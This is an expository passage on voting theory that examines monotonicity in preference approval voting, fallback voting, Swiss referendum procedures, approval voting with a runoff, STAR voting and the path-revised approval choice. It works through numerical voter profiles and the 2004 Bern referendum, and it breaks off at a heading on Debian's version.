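Both possibilities occur in a nine-voter profile that Sanver uses to illustrate the rule. With only the approved candidates listed, the ballots are:

- 3 voters: a
- 2 voters: b a c
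- 2 voters: c
- 2 voters: d b c

At level 1, a has three votes and the others have two each. At level 2, a has five and wins. If one b a c voter puts a first, a has four votes at level 1 and still wins only at level 2, with five. If both do, a has five votes at level 1 and wins there.

When no candidate has a majority, fallback voting and instant runoff both count lower choices, but instant runoff first eliminates a candidate. Fallback voting eliminates nobody, so raising x cannot change which rivals x faces.

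### The proof for the Swiss procedures

Suppose a proposal x takes effect under the Bern or the Nidwalden procedure, and some voters then raise it by changing a no to a yes or by changing a preference answer in its favour. Camps and colleagues show that x still takes effect. The same proposals pass, because x still has more yes votes than no votes and the yes and no votes on the other proposals have not changed. The number of pairwise victories cannot fall for x or rise for any rival. In the Bern tie-break, x's total of votes cannot fall and its rivals' totals cannot rise. In the Nidwalden tie-break, x's surplus cannot fall and the other surpluses stay the same.

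The argument uses only the totals for each question, so it also covers voters who leave some questions blank and voters who say they prefer a proposal they rejected to one they approved, which Bern's separate questions allow. If the status quo won because nothing passed, it still wins after voters raise it, since changing yes votes to no votes cannot make any proposal pass.

### Ties

Kamwa notes that the definitions of preference approval voting and fallback voting do not cover every kind of tie, and warns that a tie-breaking rule can itself violate desirable properties. Both rules stay monotonic if a fixed order of the candidates breaks the remaining ties, because they also satisfy Peleg's stricter condition that no new candidate enters the winning set when a winner is moved up a ballot.

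Suppose y ties with x after the raise. Under fallback voting, all the terms in the chain of inequalities must then be equal, so y also tied with x before the raise. Under preference approval voting, y was in the old top cycle and has the same approvals as before, so it also tied with x before the raise. The same argument, applied first to victories and then to the tie-break, shows that the Swiss procedures satisfy the condition.

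Majority contests can also be tied when the number of voters is even. The top-cycle argument still holds in that case because it uses only strict victories. Brams and Sanver settle tied contests by lot. For any given outcome of the lots, x does at least as well in its own contests after the raise, and the contests among its rivals are unchanged, so its chance of winning does not decrease.

### When a rival loses its approval

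The proof for preference approval voting began with the fact that no rival's approvals change. This assumption is necessary, as nine voters show:

- 1 voter: x y | z
- 2 voters: x | y z
- 1 voter: y z x |
- 1 voter: y z | x
- 1 voter: y | z x
- 2 voters: z x | y
- 1 voter: z y | x

Candidate x has 6 approvals, and y and z have 5 each, so all three are majority-approved. Candidate x beats y by 5 to 4, y beats z by 6 to 3, and z beats x by 6 to 3. Preference approval voting elects x, the most approved candidate in the cycle.

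Suppose the last voter changes from z y | x to z x | y. Candidate x moves from third place to second and now has 7 approvals. But y falls to 4 approvals and is no longer majority-approved. Only x and z remain, and z beats x by 6 to 3, so x now loses.

This is not raising as defined, because y has crossed the approval line. A voter who moved x into second place and changed nothing else would cast z x y |, approving all three candidates. Candidate x would then have 7 approvals and y would still have 5, the cycle would remain, and x would win. Changing z x y | to z x | y leaves x where it is but withdraws approval from y, the only candidate who beats z, and so x loses.

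The other rules give these results on the same ballots:

| Rule | Winner before the change | Winner after it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | x | x |
| Fallback voting | x, y and z tie | x |
| Preference approval voting | x | z |
| Nidwalden procedure | x | z |
| Bern procedure | y | z |

Under fallback voting, x, y and z each have five votes at level 2 before the change. Afterwards, x has six, y four and z five. Before the change, Bern adopts y because each proposal wins one comparison and y has the most votes in total, with 10 against 9 for z and 8 for x.

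A defender of preference approval voting can fairly reply that the voter made two changes, approving x and no longer approving y, and that the second one hurt x. Defenders of Condorcet rules make the same reply to Woodall's fifteen-voter profile. But a voter who usually approves two candidates may see only one change, replacing y with x, and x's campaign may have worked hard to bring it about.

### Ballots with a fixed number of approvals

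The reply is not available if voters must approve a fixed number of candidates, since moving x above the approval line then always pushes a rival below it. As Camps and colleagues explain, Condorcet wanted each voter to submit a list of fixed length, long enough for someone to obtain a majority but short enough that nobody had to include an unworthy name. Sertel and Yilmaz (1999), whose work Sanver discusses, treat a voter as approving the candidates in the top half of the ranking, so with four candidates each voter approves two.

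Here are nine voters who each approve exactly two of four candidates:

- 2 voters: x y | z w
- 2 voters: z x | y w
- 2 voters: x w | y z
- 2 voters: y z | x w
- 1 voter: z y | x w

Candidates x, y, z and w have 6, 5, 5 and 2 approvals. Candidate x beats y by 6 to 3, y beats z by 6 to 3, and z beats x by 5 to 4, so preference approval voting elects x. If the last voter moves x up one place, the ballot must read z x | y w. Candidate x then has 7 approvals and y has 4, so only x and z have majority approval, and x loses to z by 5 to 4.

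The ranking on that ballot has changed from z y x w to z x y w, which just moves x up one place. So if voters must approve exactly two candidates, preference approval voting becomes a rule for ranked ballots, and it violates monotonicity in the ordinary sense.

It fails in the same way as instant runoff. In the earlier seventeen-voter example, a took first places from b, whom it could beat, and so had to face c. Here x takes an approval from y, whom it can beat, and so has to face z. This can happen because voters must approve a fixed number of candidates, so approving another candidate means withdrawing approval from someone else, just as moving a candidate into first place displaces the one already there. Voters who may approve as many candidates as they like do not have to make that trade.

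This failure cannot occur with three candidates if the number of voters is odd. When each voter approves two candidates, they disapprove only the one they rank last. So y would lose its majority only if more than half of the voters ranked it last. All those voters would prefer z to y, so y could not beat z.

The other two rules remain monotonic when the number of approvals is fixed. Approval voting becomes a positional scoring rule that gives one point for each place above the line, so it is monotonic. Under fallback voting, moving x into a voter's approved list may push y off the end, but the proof still holds because it allows rivals' counts to fall. An organisation that wants a monotonic rule with a fixed number of approvals can therefore use either of these, but not preference approval voting.

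## When is approval voting followed by a runoff monotonic?

In approval voting with a runoff, the two candidates with the most approvals become finalists, and the one more voters prefer wins. If voters rank the candidates and mark an approval line, officials can do both counts at once, using the line to find the finalists and the rankings to decide between them. Sanver uses three voters to show that the winner may lack majority approval. One votes a | b, one votes b a |, and one votes | b a, approving nobody. Candidate a has two approvals and b has one, but b wins the runoff by 2 to 1.

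In the eight-voter profile from the first section, c and a are the two most approved candidates, and a beats c in the runoff by 6 to 2.

### The proof

Sanver states that the rule is monotonic and leaves the proof to the reader. The proof relies on the fact that if a candidate x is a finalist, its opponent is the most approved of the other candidates.

Suppose x beats y in the runoff, and some voters then raise x. No rival's approvals change, and x's approvals do not fall, so x is still a finalist and y is still the most approved of the others. Every voter who preferred x to y still does, and some others may now do so too. Candidate x therefore still faces y and does at least as well as before.

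So once x has enough approvals to reach the runoff, further approvals do not affect the result, and only a change in the voters' preferences between x and y can.

When candidates tie for second place, Sanver breaks the tie by a fixed order of the candidates, which preserves the proof. In a list of candidates sorted by approvals, with ties settled by the fixed order, raising x can only move x up. The others keep their order, so the highest-placed of them stays the same.

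Delemazure, Lang and colleagues (2022), in *Approval with Runoff*, instead leave ties unbroken and put the winner of every possible runoff into the winning set. A pair can reach the runoff if no other pair has more approvals in total. Suppose x beats y in one of these runoffs and then gains t approvals. The total for x and y rises by t, and no other pair's total rises by more, so x and y can still be the finalists and x stays in the winning set. The rule also satisfies Peleg's condition that no new candidate joins the winning set, because any pair that can reach the runoff after the raise could do so before it, and any rival who does not lose to x afterwards did not lose to x before.

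The proof assumes that both stages use the same ballots. If the election has two separate rounds, voters may change their minds between them, for example after debates or endorsements. Extra approvals for x in the first round still cannot change x's opponent, but there is no guarantee of how people will vote in the second.

### Why a limit on approvals removes the protection

Plurality with a runoff is the same procedure, except that each voter approves exactly one candidate. Moving x to first place on a ballot therefore takes a vote from a rival. That rival can then miss the runoff, where x could have beaten it, as happened when a moved up in the first seventeen-voter example.

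Requiring each voter to approve a larger fixed number of candidates does not make the rule monotonic. In the previous section's example, nine voters each approve exactly two candidates, and y and z tie for second place behind x. If the fixed tie-breaking order puts y ahead of z, x meets y in the runoff and wins. When the last voter raises x above the approval line, y loses an approval, so x meets z instead and loses.

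To be monotonic, a runoff rule therefore needs more from its first stage than a single-stage rule does. A drop in a rival's score cannot hurt x if the highest scorer wins outright, but it can before a runoff, because it may eliminate a rival x would beat. Baldwin's rule with three candidates fails monotonicity for this reason, since it amounts to a runoff between the two candidates with the highest Borda scores.

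### Choosing finalists with different supporters

The two most approved candidates may appeal to the same voters. In an example from Delemazure and colleagues, two voters approve only a, one approves only b, and ten approve both but prefer b. Candidate b wins the runoff by 11 to 2. Now suppose a's party also nominates a', a clone of a, meaning that every voter approves both or neither and ranks them the same way against everyone else. Then a and a' have 12 approvals each and b has 11, so b misses the runoff.

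To prevent this, Delemazure and colleagues borrow rules designed to elect committees from approval ballots and use them to choose a "committee" of two finalists. Let n(x) be the number of voters who approve x, and n(x, y) the number who approve both x and y. Several of these rules choose the pair with the highest value of

n(x) + n(y) − α · n(x, y),

where α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the penalty for shared supporters. With α = 0, this gives the two most approved candidates. With α = ½, it is proportional approval voting, under which a voter contributes 1 point for one approved finalist and 1½ for two. With α = 1, it is the Chamberlin-Courant rule, which counts the voters who approve at least one finalist.

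The choice can change who wins. Suppose 2 voters approve only a, 6 approve a and b, 4 approve a, b and c, 4 approve c and d, and 1 approves only d. Suppose also that b beats a by 12 to 5 in the voters' rankings, and that a beats c by 13 to 4 and d by 12 to 5.

| How the rule chooses finalists | Score of a and b | Score of a and c | Score of a and d | Winner of the runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two most approved (α = 0) | 22 | 20 | 17 | b |
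| Proportional approval (α = ½) | 17 | 18 | 17 | a |
| Chamberlin-Courant (α = 1) | 12 | 16 | 17 | a |

Delemazure and colleagues also study rules that choose the finalists one at a time. The most approved candidate x is chosen first, then the candidate y with the highest value of n(y) − α · n(x, y). In the method of Eneström and Phragmén, α is the smaller of 1 and a quota of votes divided by n(x). Another method by Phragmén treats each place as a load shared by the candidate's supporters, and chooses the second finalist to keep the heaviest load on any voter low. Under split approval, each voter has one vote, divided equally among the candidates they approve, and the two candidates with the highest totals advance.

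### How a raised candidate gets a different opponent

Of all these rules, only the choice of the two most approved candidates gives a monotonic runoff. Delemazure and colleagues prove this with fourteen voters:

- 2 voters: a | b c
- 1 voter: b | c a
- 1 voter: c | b a
- 10 voters: c a b |

Candidate a has 12 approvals, b and c have 11 each, and for every pair of candidates, ten voters approve both. Candidate a is therefore sure of a place in the runoff, and b and c tie for the other. Since a beats b by 12 to 2 but loses to c by 12 to 2, the winning set contains a and c.

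Now the voter with the ballot b | c a raises a, voting b a | c. Candidate a now has 13 approvals. Eleven voters approve both a and b, but only ten approve both a and c. Under proportional approval voting, a and b score 13 + 11 − 5½ = 18½, while a and c score 13 + 11 − 5 = 19. So a faces c in the runoff and loses by 11 to 3.

This example starts from a tie, but the failure does not depend on one. Here are 29 voters:

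- 4 voters: a | b c
- 3 voters: b | c a
- 2 voters: c | b a
- 20 voters: c a b |

Candidates a, b and c have 24, 23 and 22 approvals, and every pair shares twenty supporters. All the rules send a and b to the runoff, and a wins by 24 to 5. If the three b | c a voters change to b a | c, the scores of the pairs change as follows:

| How the rule chooses finalists | a and b, before | a and c, before | a and b, after | a and c, after | Winner after |
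|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two most approved | 47 | 46 | 50 | 49 | a |
| Proportional approval | 37 | 36 | 38½ | 39 | c |
| Chamberlin-Courant | 27 | 26 | 27 | 29 | c |

In the last two rows, a now meets c and loses by 22 to 7. The one-at-a-time rules and split approval give the same result. Under split approval, the three voters now each give b half a vote instead of a whole one, so b's total falls from 9⅔ to 8⅙, below c's 8⅔.

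Suppose t voters who approve y but not z start to approve x. The score of the pair x and y rises by only (1 − α)t, because these voters now approve both, while the score of x and z rises by the full t. If y's lead over z was less than αt, z replaces y as x's opponent in the runoff, which is possible unless α = 0.

Candidate c is the Condorcet winner throughout, so approval voting with a runoff treats a consistently but passes over the Condorcet winner both times.

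### Monotonicity and protection against clones conflict

Delemazure and colleagues show that no method of choosing the finalists makes the rule both monotonic and protected against clones, as long as the finalists depend only on the approvals and the rule treats all voters alike and all candidates alike. Protection against clones means that adding a clone of a candidate doesn't change whether any other candidate wins, and that the original or its clone wins exactly when the original would have won without the clone.

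Suppose a rule has both properties. One voter approves only a, one approves only b, one approves only c, and ten approve all three. The approvals are symmetric among the candidates, so any pair may reach the runoff.

1. Let the ballots be a | b c, b | c a, c | a b and ten of c a b |. Candidate a beats b by 12 to 1, so a is in the winning set. The second voter now changes to b a | c. By monotonicity a stays in the winning set, but c beats a by 11 to 2. So a and b must still be a possible pair of finalists.
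2. Since the finalists depend only on approvals, a and b remain a possible pair if the ten voters switch to c b a |. Now b beats a by 11 to 2 and is in the winning set. The first voter changes from a | b c to a b | c. By monotonicity b stays in the winning set, but c beats b by 11 to 2. So a and b must again be a possible pair.
3. The same voters now approve a and b, and everyone ranks both of them on the same side of c, so they are clones. Without b, candidate c would beat a by 11 to 2. Protection against clones therefore requires that neither a nor b wins when b is added. But if a and b can be the finalists, one of them can win, which is a contradiction.

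The raises in the proof make the groups of voters who support a and b overlap more and more. A rule that protects against clones must eventually stop sending both to the runoff, so one of them no longer faces an opponent it could beat.

Delemazure and colleagues find that choosing the finalists by the Chamberlin-Courant rule protects against clones, except when some candidate is approved by every voter who approves anyone. An organisation has to choose between this protection and monotonicity. The case for protection is stronger where parties can easily nominate several similar candidates.

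### What monotonicity means for a committee

All the rules above satisfy *candidate monotonicity*, the basic monotonicity condition for committee rules. It requires that a committee member keep their seat if they gain an approval and nothing else changes.

*The Method of Eneström and Phragmén for Parliamentary Elections* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2019) gives a short proof that this method is monotonic. In each round, the candidate with the most support takes one seat, and the ballots that supported this candidate lose one quota of value in total, or all their value if they have less than a quota. Suppose x originally wins a seat in round t and then gains approvals. Unless x now wins earlier, the first t − 1 rounds elect the same people and reduce the ballots by the same proportions, because x's extra approvals do not affect anyone else's support. In round t, x has at least as much support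 as before and its rivals have the same, so x takes the seat.

Thiele's elimination method starts with all the candidates and repeatedly drops the one whose removal reduces voters' satisfaction the least. According to Camps and colleagues, it lacks even this property, although voters only submit approvals.

Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus (2019) extend the condition to groups in *Monotonicity axioms in approval-based multi-winner voting rules*. Suppose a voter who approved none of a group of committee members starts to approve all of them. The strong version requires every member of the group to keep a seat, while the weak version requires at least one to do so. The two versions are the same when the group has one member.

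An election with thirteen voters and three seats under the Chamberlin-Courant rule shows the difference. Six pairs of voters approve {a, d}, {a, e}, {c, d}, {c, e}, {b} and {a} respectively, and one voter approves only d. The winning committee is a, b and c, which leaves only the last voter without an approved member. If the two voters who approve only a also approve b and c, the winning committee becomes b, d and e, which gives every voter an approved member. Candidate b keeps its seat, but c loses its seat despite gaining two approvals.

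When the set of voters stays the same, every rule that Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus examine satisfies at least the weak version. Among the rules used above to choose finalists, the two-most-approved rule and split approval satisfy the strong version. But split approval does not give a monotonic runoff, so even the strong version does not guarantee one.

This is because these conditions protect only a candidate's own seat. That makes sense for a committee such as a parliament, whose members all take their seats together, and Camps and colleagues argue that a voter who approves two candidates should not mind which one represents them. But in a runoff, the other member of the "committee" is the candidate's opponent. The full rule stays monotonic if x's extra approvals leave the same two finalists, as they do when the first stage chooses the two most approved candidates.

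### Score voting with an automatic runoff

STAR voting ("score then automatic runoff") replaces approvals with scores. Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023) describe the method in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*. Voters give each candidate 0 to 5 stars, the two candidates with the highest totals become finalists, and the finalist whom more voters scored higher than the other wins. Wolk directs an organisation that promotes the system. The runoff gives voters a reason not to award five stars to everyone they find tolerable, since a ballot that scores both finalists equally does not count in the second stage.

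The proof for approval voting with a runoff also works for STAR voting. Suppose x wins and some voters then give x more stars without changing any other score. The rivals' totals stay the same, so x meets the same opponent and does at least as well against that opponent. Warren D. Smith, a critic of STAR, gives this argument in *STAR voting* (2018). (He is not the J. H. Smith who proved the theorem about elimination rules.)

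Warren Smith objects that voters who change their minds often rescore the whole ballot, which can make a candidate lose after gaining support. In one example with 29 voters, 9 give a 5 stars, b 1 and c none, 12 give b 5, c 1 and a none, and 8 give c 5, a 1 and b none. The totals are 53 for a, 69 for b and 52 for c, and a beats b in the runoff by 17 to 12. Suppose five of the b supporters decide that a is best. All five now give a 5 stars and c none, while two give b 1 star and three give b none. The totals become 78 for a, 46 for b and 47 for c, so a faces c in the runoff and loses by 15 to 14.

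As with preference approval voting, a defender can fairly reply that these voters also withdrew support from a rival, and they took away far more stars than they needed to. But the scale sometimes leaves voters no choice, as seven voters show:

- 3 voters: z 5, x 2, y 0
- 2 voters: y 5, x 4, z 0
- 1 voter: x 5, y 2, z 0
- 1 voter: y 5, z 1, x 0

The totals are 19 for x, 17 for y and 16 for z, and x beats y in the runoff by 4 to 3. The two voters who gave y 5 stars and x 4 now come to prefer x. If they raise x to 5, level with y, x still wins. But 5 is the maximum, so to put x above y they must lower y. If they give x 5 and y 4, the totals become 21 for x, 15 for y and 16 for z. The runoff is then between x and z, and x loses by 4 to 3, even though the only change in the two voters' rankings is that x moved above y.

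On a ballot with an approval line, the same change turns y x | z into x y | z. Both candidates remain approved, and x still meets y in the runoff. STAR is thus monotonic for scores but not for rankings, whereas approval voting with a runoff is monotonic for both approvals and rankings. This is because the approval line and the ranking are separate, while in STAR the same scores determine both the totals and the preferences. Warren Smith notes that with three candidates and only the scores 2, 1 and 0, each used once per ballot, STAR is the same as Baldwin's rule.

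Ties need care as well. According to BetterVoting's *STAR Voting Ties*, the official protocol settles a tie between two candidates for a place in the runoff in favour of the one whom more voters scored higher. If more than two candidates tie, the most five-star ratings decide. The method can therefore change when x leaves a tie, as five voters show:

- 1 voter: x 5, z 2, y 1
- 1 voter: x 5, z 3, y 0
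- 2 voters: y 5, z 1, x 0
- 1 voter: z 5, x 2, y 1

All three candidates have 12 stars. Candidates x and y have two five-star ratings each, and z has one. If the two candidates with the most five-star ratings advance, x faces y in the runoff and wins by 3 to 2. If the last voter gives x 3 stars instead of 2, x has 13 stars and advances, leaving y and z tied for the other runoff place. More voters prefer z to y, so z advances and beats x by 3 to 2.

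The protocol does not specify exactly how to fill two places from a three-way tie. If officials instead fill one place by five-star ratings and then apply the two-candidate rule to the remaining pair, z wins both before and after the change, so the change does not take a win away from x. Breaking ties by a fixed order of the candidates, like Sanver's, avoids the problem.

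## How do rules that revise approval scores work?

Approval voting with a runoff uses approvals to pick the finalists and then only preferences to pick the winner. Camps and colleagues combine approvals and preferences before comparing any candidates. Their rule, the path-revised approval choice, first revises each candidate's support and opposition based on how voters rank the candidates against each other. It then elects the candidate with the strongest approval, much as approval voting does.

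### A majority cycle through the approval line

The problem they start from has 100 voters and two candidates:

- 25 voters: a | b
- 35 voters: b a |
- 40 voters: | b a

In an example with 100 voters, 60 approve a and 35 approve b, but 75 prefer b to a. Approval voting, preference approval voting, fallback voting and the Swiss procedures all choose a. Approval voting with a runoff chooses b, although 65 voters disapprove of b.

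Write 0 for the default option, which stands for the approval line. The three ballots become a 0 b, b a 0 and 0 b a, with these pairwise counts:

| | a | b | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 25 | 60 |
| **b** | 75 | – | 35 |
| **0** | 40 | 65 | – |

Voters prefer a to the default option by 60 to 40, the default option to b by 65 to 35, and b to a by 75 to 25. This is a Condorcet cycle, even though there are only two candidates. If the default option is the status quo, a majority would prefer a different outcome whichever of the three is chosen.

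### The weakest premise

Camps, Mora and Saumell (2011), in *Social Choice Rules Driven by Propositional Logic*, treat the number of voters behind a statement as the group's degree of belief in it. In the example, the group believes "a is good" to degree 60 and "a is bad" to degree 40. These beliefs have to respect a logical constraint: if x is good and y is bad, then x is preferable to y. The constraint can be rearranged into two others:

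- If y is good and x is preferable to y, then x is good.
- If y is bad and y is preferable to x, then x is bad.

The method then relies on an old principle, which Camps and colleagues trace to ancient philosophy, that a conclusion deserves at least as much support as the weakest of its premises. In the example, it works as follows:

- **"b is good"** has 35 voters behind it. But 60 support "a is good" and 75 support "b is preferable to a". Together these imply that b is good, so its support rises to 60.
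- **"a is bad"** has 40 voters behind it. But 65 support "b is bad" and 75 support "b is preferable to a", so its support rises to 65.
- **"a is good"** stays at 60 and **"b is bad"** stays at 65. An argument for either would need the premise that a is preferable to b, which only 25 voters support.

The first round also raises the support for "a is preferable to b" to 60, because 60 voters support "a is good" and 65 support "b is bad". Since new support can strengthen further arguments, the method repeats the process until no support rises, which in this example happens in the second round.

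The revised support of 65 for "a is bad" measures the strength of an argument, not the number of voters who disapprove of a, which is only 40. Those 40 are also the only voters who accept both premises of the argument, since the other 25 who disapprove of b prefer a to b. The justification for the revision is that the three majorities cannot all prevail, and the one in favour of a is the smallest. Camps and colleagues prove that the revision changes no verdict if complete ballots produce no ties and the majority opinions are already consistent.

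### Path scores

With a default option, all of this reduces to one calculation on the pairwise counts V(x, y). A path from x to y is a chain of options that starts at x and ends at y, and it is as strong as its weakest link. The path score of x over y is the strength of the strongest path:

V\*(x, y) = max over all paths x = x₀, x₁, …, xₘ = y of min(V(x₀, x₁), V(x₁, x₂), …, V(xₘ₋₁, xₘ))

The direct comparison is a path, so a path score is never lower than the original count. Paths that visit an option twice never raise the score, because removing the loop leaves a path at least as strong.

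With three options, each pair has just one indirect path to consider:

| Pair | Direct count | Indirect path | Path score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over 0 | 60 | through b: min(25, 35) = 25 | 60 |
| 0 over a | 40 | through b: min(65, 75) = 65 | 65 |
| b over 0 | 35 | through a: min(75, 60) = 60 | 60 |
| 0 over b | 65 | through a: min(40, 25) = 25 | 65 |
| a over b | 25 | through 0: min(60, 65) = 60 | 60 |
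| b over a | 75 | through 0: min(35, 40) = 35 | 75 |

For longer lists of options, a computer can use the Floyd-Warshall algorithm, which takes each option in turn as a possible intermediate stop. For each stop i and each pair j and k, it replaces the score of j over k with min(V\*(j, i), V\*(i, k)) if that is higher. After each stop is processed, every entry holds the strength of the strongest path that uses only the stops processed so far, so the table is complete after the last one. Ten options take 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 steps. Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, warns that the intermediate stop must be the outermost loop, or a single pass may miss some paths.

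Path scores never produce cycles, because if x beats y on path scores and y beats z, then x beats z. The proof uses the fact that joining a path from x to y with a path from y to z gives a path from x to z, so V\*(x, z) is at least the smaller of V\*(x, y) and V\*(y, z).

Suppose first that V\*(x, y) ≤ V\*(y, z). Then V\*(x, z) ≥ V\*(x, y) > V\*(y, x). Joining paths from y to z and from z to x gives V\*(y, x) ≥ min(V\*(y, z), V\*(z, x)). Since V\*(y, z) is larger than V\*(y, x), the minimum must be V\*(z, x), so V\*(z, x) ≤ V\*(y, x) < V\*(x, z). The other case works the same way, with V\*(y, z) and V\*(z, y) in place of V\*(x, y) and V\*(y, x).

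### Acceptability and the winner

The path score of x over the default option is the revised support for approving x, and the path score of the default option over x is the revised support for disapproving x. The difference is the acceptability of x:

acceptability of x = V\*(x, 0) − V\*(0, x)

The path-revised approval choice is the candidate with the highest acceptability, if that is above zero. Otherwise the default option wins, tied with any candidate whose acceptability is exactly zero. In the 100-voter example, a and b both have an acceptability of 60 − 65 = −5, so the status quo remains.

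The two articles calculate the same scores differently. The earlier article calls its rule the goodness method. Under this rule, the strongest argument for "x is good" may involve several candidates: x is preferable to y, y is preferable to z, and z is good. Approving z means preferring it to the default option, so this argument is a path from x to the default option. Conversely, a path from x to the default option that visits no option twice reaches the default option only at its last step, so all its other links compare candidates. Arguments for "x is bad" correspond in the same way to paths from the default option to x. The goodness method does not assume that preferences between candidates are transitive, but this affects only the scores between candidates, which acceptability doesn't depend on.

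The articles differ on what to do when every acceptability is negative. The goodness method still elects the highest scorer, as the lesser evil, so a and b would tie in the example. That makes sense when an office has to be filled, but in a referendum it makes sense to keep the status quo.

An example with thirteen voters shows a longer argument at work:

- 5 voters: a | b c
- 4 voters: b c | a
- 3 voters: c | a b
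- 1 voter: a c | b

| | Approve | Disapprove | Revised support | Revised opposition | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | +1 |
| **b** | 4 | 9 | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| **c** | 8 | 5 | 8 | 9 | −1 |

Only c has majority approval. But nine voters disapprove of b and nine prefer b to c, so opposition to c rises from 5 to 9. Nine voters prefer a to b, nine prefer b to c, and eight approve of c, so support for a rises from 6 to 8. The path-revised approval choice is therefore a, even though voters disapprove of a by 7 to 6. Approval voting elects c, as do all the rules in the two previous sections that use an approval line with a free number of approvals, except those that choose finalists with different supporters.

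The path-revised approval choice is monotonic, but the proof is longer than for approval voting because raising one candidate can also increase a rival's revised support.

### The Bern referendum of 2004

A cycle like the one in the 100-voter example occurred in the canton of Bern on 28 November 2004, in a vote on how to raise the salaries of state employees (Bochsler 2009, *The Marquis de Condorcet goes to Bern*). Under the status quo, employees received an automatic increase every year. The cantonal parliament wanted increases to depend on performance. A referendum committee proposed a "people's amendment" that would have distributed half of the money automatically and half by performance.

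The official counts were:

| Question | First figure | Second figure |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's proposal, yes and no | 109,812 | 102,796 |
| People's amendment, yes and no | 104,144 | 106,832 |
| Parliament's proposal against people's amendment | 101,586 | 106,863 |

Only parliament's proposal passed, so it became law, although more voters preferred the amendment.

Write p for parliament's proposal and q for the people's amendment. The path scores against the default option, here the status quo, are:

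- **p over 0:** 109,812 directly. The path through q has a strength of only min(101,586, 104,144) = 101,586.
- **0 over p:** 102,796 directly, but min(106,832, 106,863) = 106,832 through q.
- **q over 0:** 104,144 directly, but min(106,863, 109,812) = 106,863 through p.
- **0 over q:** 106,832 directly. The path through p has a strength of only min(102,796, 101,586) = 101,586.

The acceptability of parliament's proposal is 109,812 − 106,832 = 2,980, and that of the people's amendment is 106,863 − 106,832 = 31, so the rule agrees with the official result. Before the revision, parliament's proposal had a surplus of 7,016 yes votes and the amendment had a deficit of 2,688. The voters' preference for the amendment narrows this gap considerably.

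The press took the result as proof that the three questions had confused voters, and Bern's ballot does allow contradictory answers. Bochsler had no individual ballots, but examined the totals for 389 municipalities. In 354 of them, which held 89 percent of the electorate, the majorities were consistent, yet their combined votes formed the same cycle as the canton's.

Bochsler thinks strategic voting is a more likely cause. The amendment was a compromise between the other two options, so one might have expected supporters of performance pay to prefer it to the status quo, but the right-wing parties recommended voting against it. If 1,345 of the people who voted against the amendment had voted for it, it would have passed and beaten parliament's proposal under Bern's procedure.

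The path-revised approval choice would have been harder to change. After 1,345 such changes, parliament's proposal would still lead by 4,325 to 1,376. The amendment would win only after 4,853 changes, when its surplus of yes votes over no votes exceeds that of parliament's proposal.

### Incomplete ballots

In Bern, 225,758 people voted, but between 13,000 and 18,000 of them left each question blank. The rule still works because it uses only the pairwise counts, which need not add up to the number of voters. Camps and colleagues count a voter who ranks x and y equally as half a vote for x over y and half a vote for y over x. A voter who says nothing about x and y adds to neither count.

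Election officials still have to decide what an omission means. In an example with 25 voters, a ballot may stop at any point, and the position of 0 marks the approval line:

- 9 voters: a b c d 0
- 1 voter: b a c d 0
- 1 voter: d 0
- 5 voters: a d 0 b c
- 9 voters: c

Camps and colleagues assume that voters prefer every option they list to every option they omit, and infer nothing about preferences between two omitted options. A voter who casts the ballot d 0, where 0 is the default option, therefore disapproves of a, b and c. A voter who casts the ballot c approves of c but neither approves nor disapproves of the others, because the ballot also omits the default option.

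| | Approve | Disapprove | Surplus | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 15 | 1 | 14 | 15 − 6 = 9 |
| **b** | 10 | 6 | 4 | 15 − 6 = 9 |
| **c** | 19 | 6 | 13 | 19 − 6 = 13 |
| **d** | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 − 6 = 10 |

The path-revised approval choice is c, although d has the largest surplus of approvals over disapprovals and a is the Condorcet winner. Nobody disapproves of d directly, but d's revised opposition is 6 because six voters disapprove of c and 19 prefer c to d.

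The result depends on how officials read the last nine ballots. If they treat a, b and d as disapproved on those ballots, the opposition to b rises to 15. Fifteen voters also prefer b to c, so the revised opposition to c rises to 15 as well, and c's acceptability falls to 4. Candidate a then wins with an acceptability of 15 − 10 = 5. An organisation that uses the rule should therefore tell voters in advance how it will treat candidates they leave out.

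### Preferences among disapproved candidates

Fallback voting ignores how voters rank the candidates they disapprove of. Camps and colleagues consider this unfair to voters who approve none of the candidates with a chance of winning but still prefer one of them to another. Path scores count these preferences like any others.

Voters' preferences between candidates they disapprove of can decide the winner. In the 100-voter example, the 40 voters who disapprove of both candidates rank b above a. If they ranked a above b instead, 65 voters would prefer a to b and only 35 would prefer b to a. The argument against a would lose its strength, and a would win with an acceptability of 60 − 40 = 20. If the 40 voters expressed no preference between the two, a would also win with 20.

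This also gives them a strategy. Suppose they really prefer a to b but like the status quo best. Ranking b above a gets them the status quo, although 60 of the 100 voters approve a. The move is fairly safe, because b cannot win when 65 voters disapprove of it and a has at least as strong a claim. This is consistent with monotonicity, because they lower a on their ballots and a loses.

### The difference from Schulze's method

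Markus Schulze proposed a voting method based on path scores in 1997. An option x beats y if the strongest path from x to y is stronger than the strongest path from y to x. The winners are the options that no other option beats, and there is always at least one because these wins cannot form a cycle. Schulze's method treats all options alike, including the default option if it is on the ballot. The path-revised approval choice uses the same scores but compares each candidate only with the default option.

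Schulze's method is thus meant to find the best option overall, while the path-revised approval choice is meant to find the option that is most surely better than the default. The second aim is close to Condorcet's late view that electing someone worthy matters more than having a small chance of electing the worthiest.

| Example | Schulze's method | Path-revised approval choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 voters | default option | default option |
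| 13 voters | a | a |
| 25 voters | a | c |
| Eight voters, from the first section | a and d tie | c |
| Bern referendum | people's amendment | parliament's proposal |

In the eight-voter profile, c has an acceptability of 8 − 3 = 5, while a has 3 and b and d have 2 each.

For Bern, Camps and colleagues state that Schulze's method would also choose parliament's proposal, but under the official counts they reproduce, it would choose the amendment. The path score of the amendment over parliament's proposal is 106,863. The reverse score is 106,832, because 109,812 voters preferred parliament's proposal to the status quo and 106,832 preferred the status quo to the amendment. The amendment also beats the status quo by 31 votes. It still wins if a link's strength is measured by the margin between the two sides, which is one of the other measures Schulze allows.

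### Debian's version

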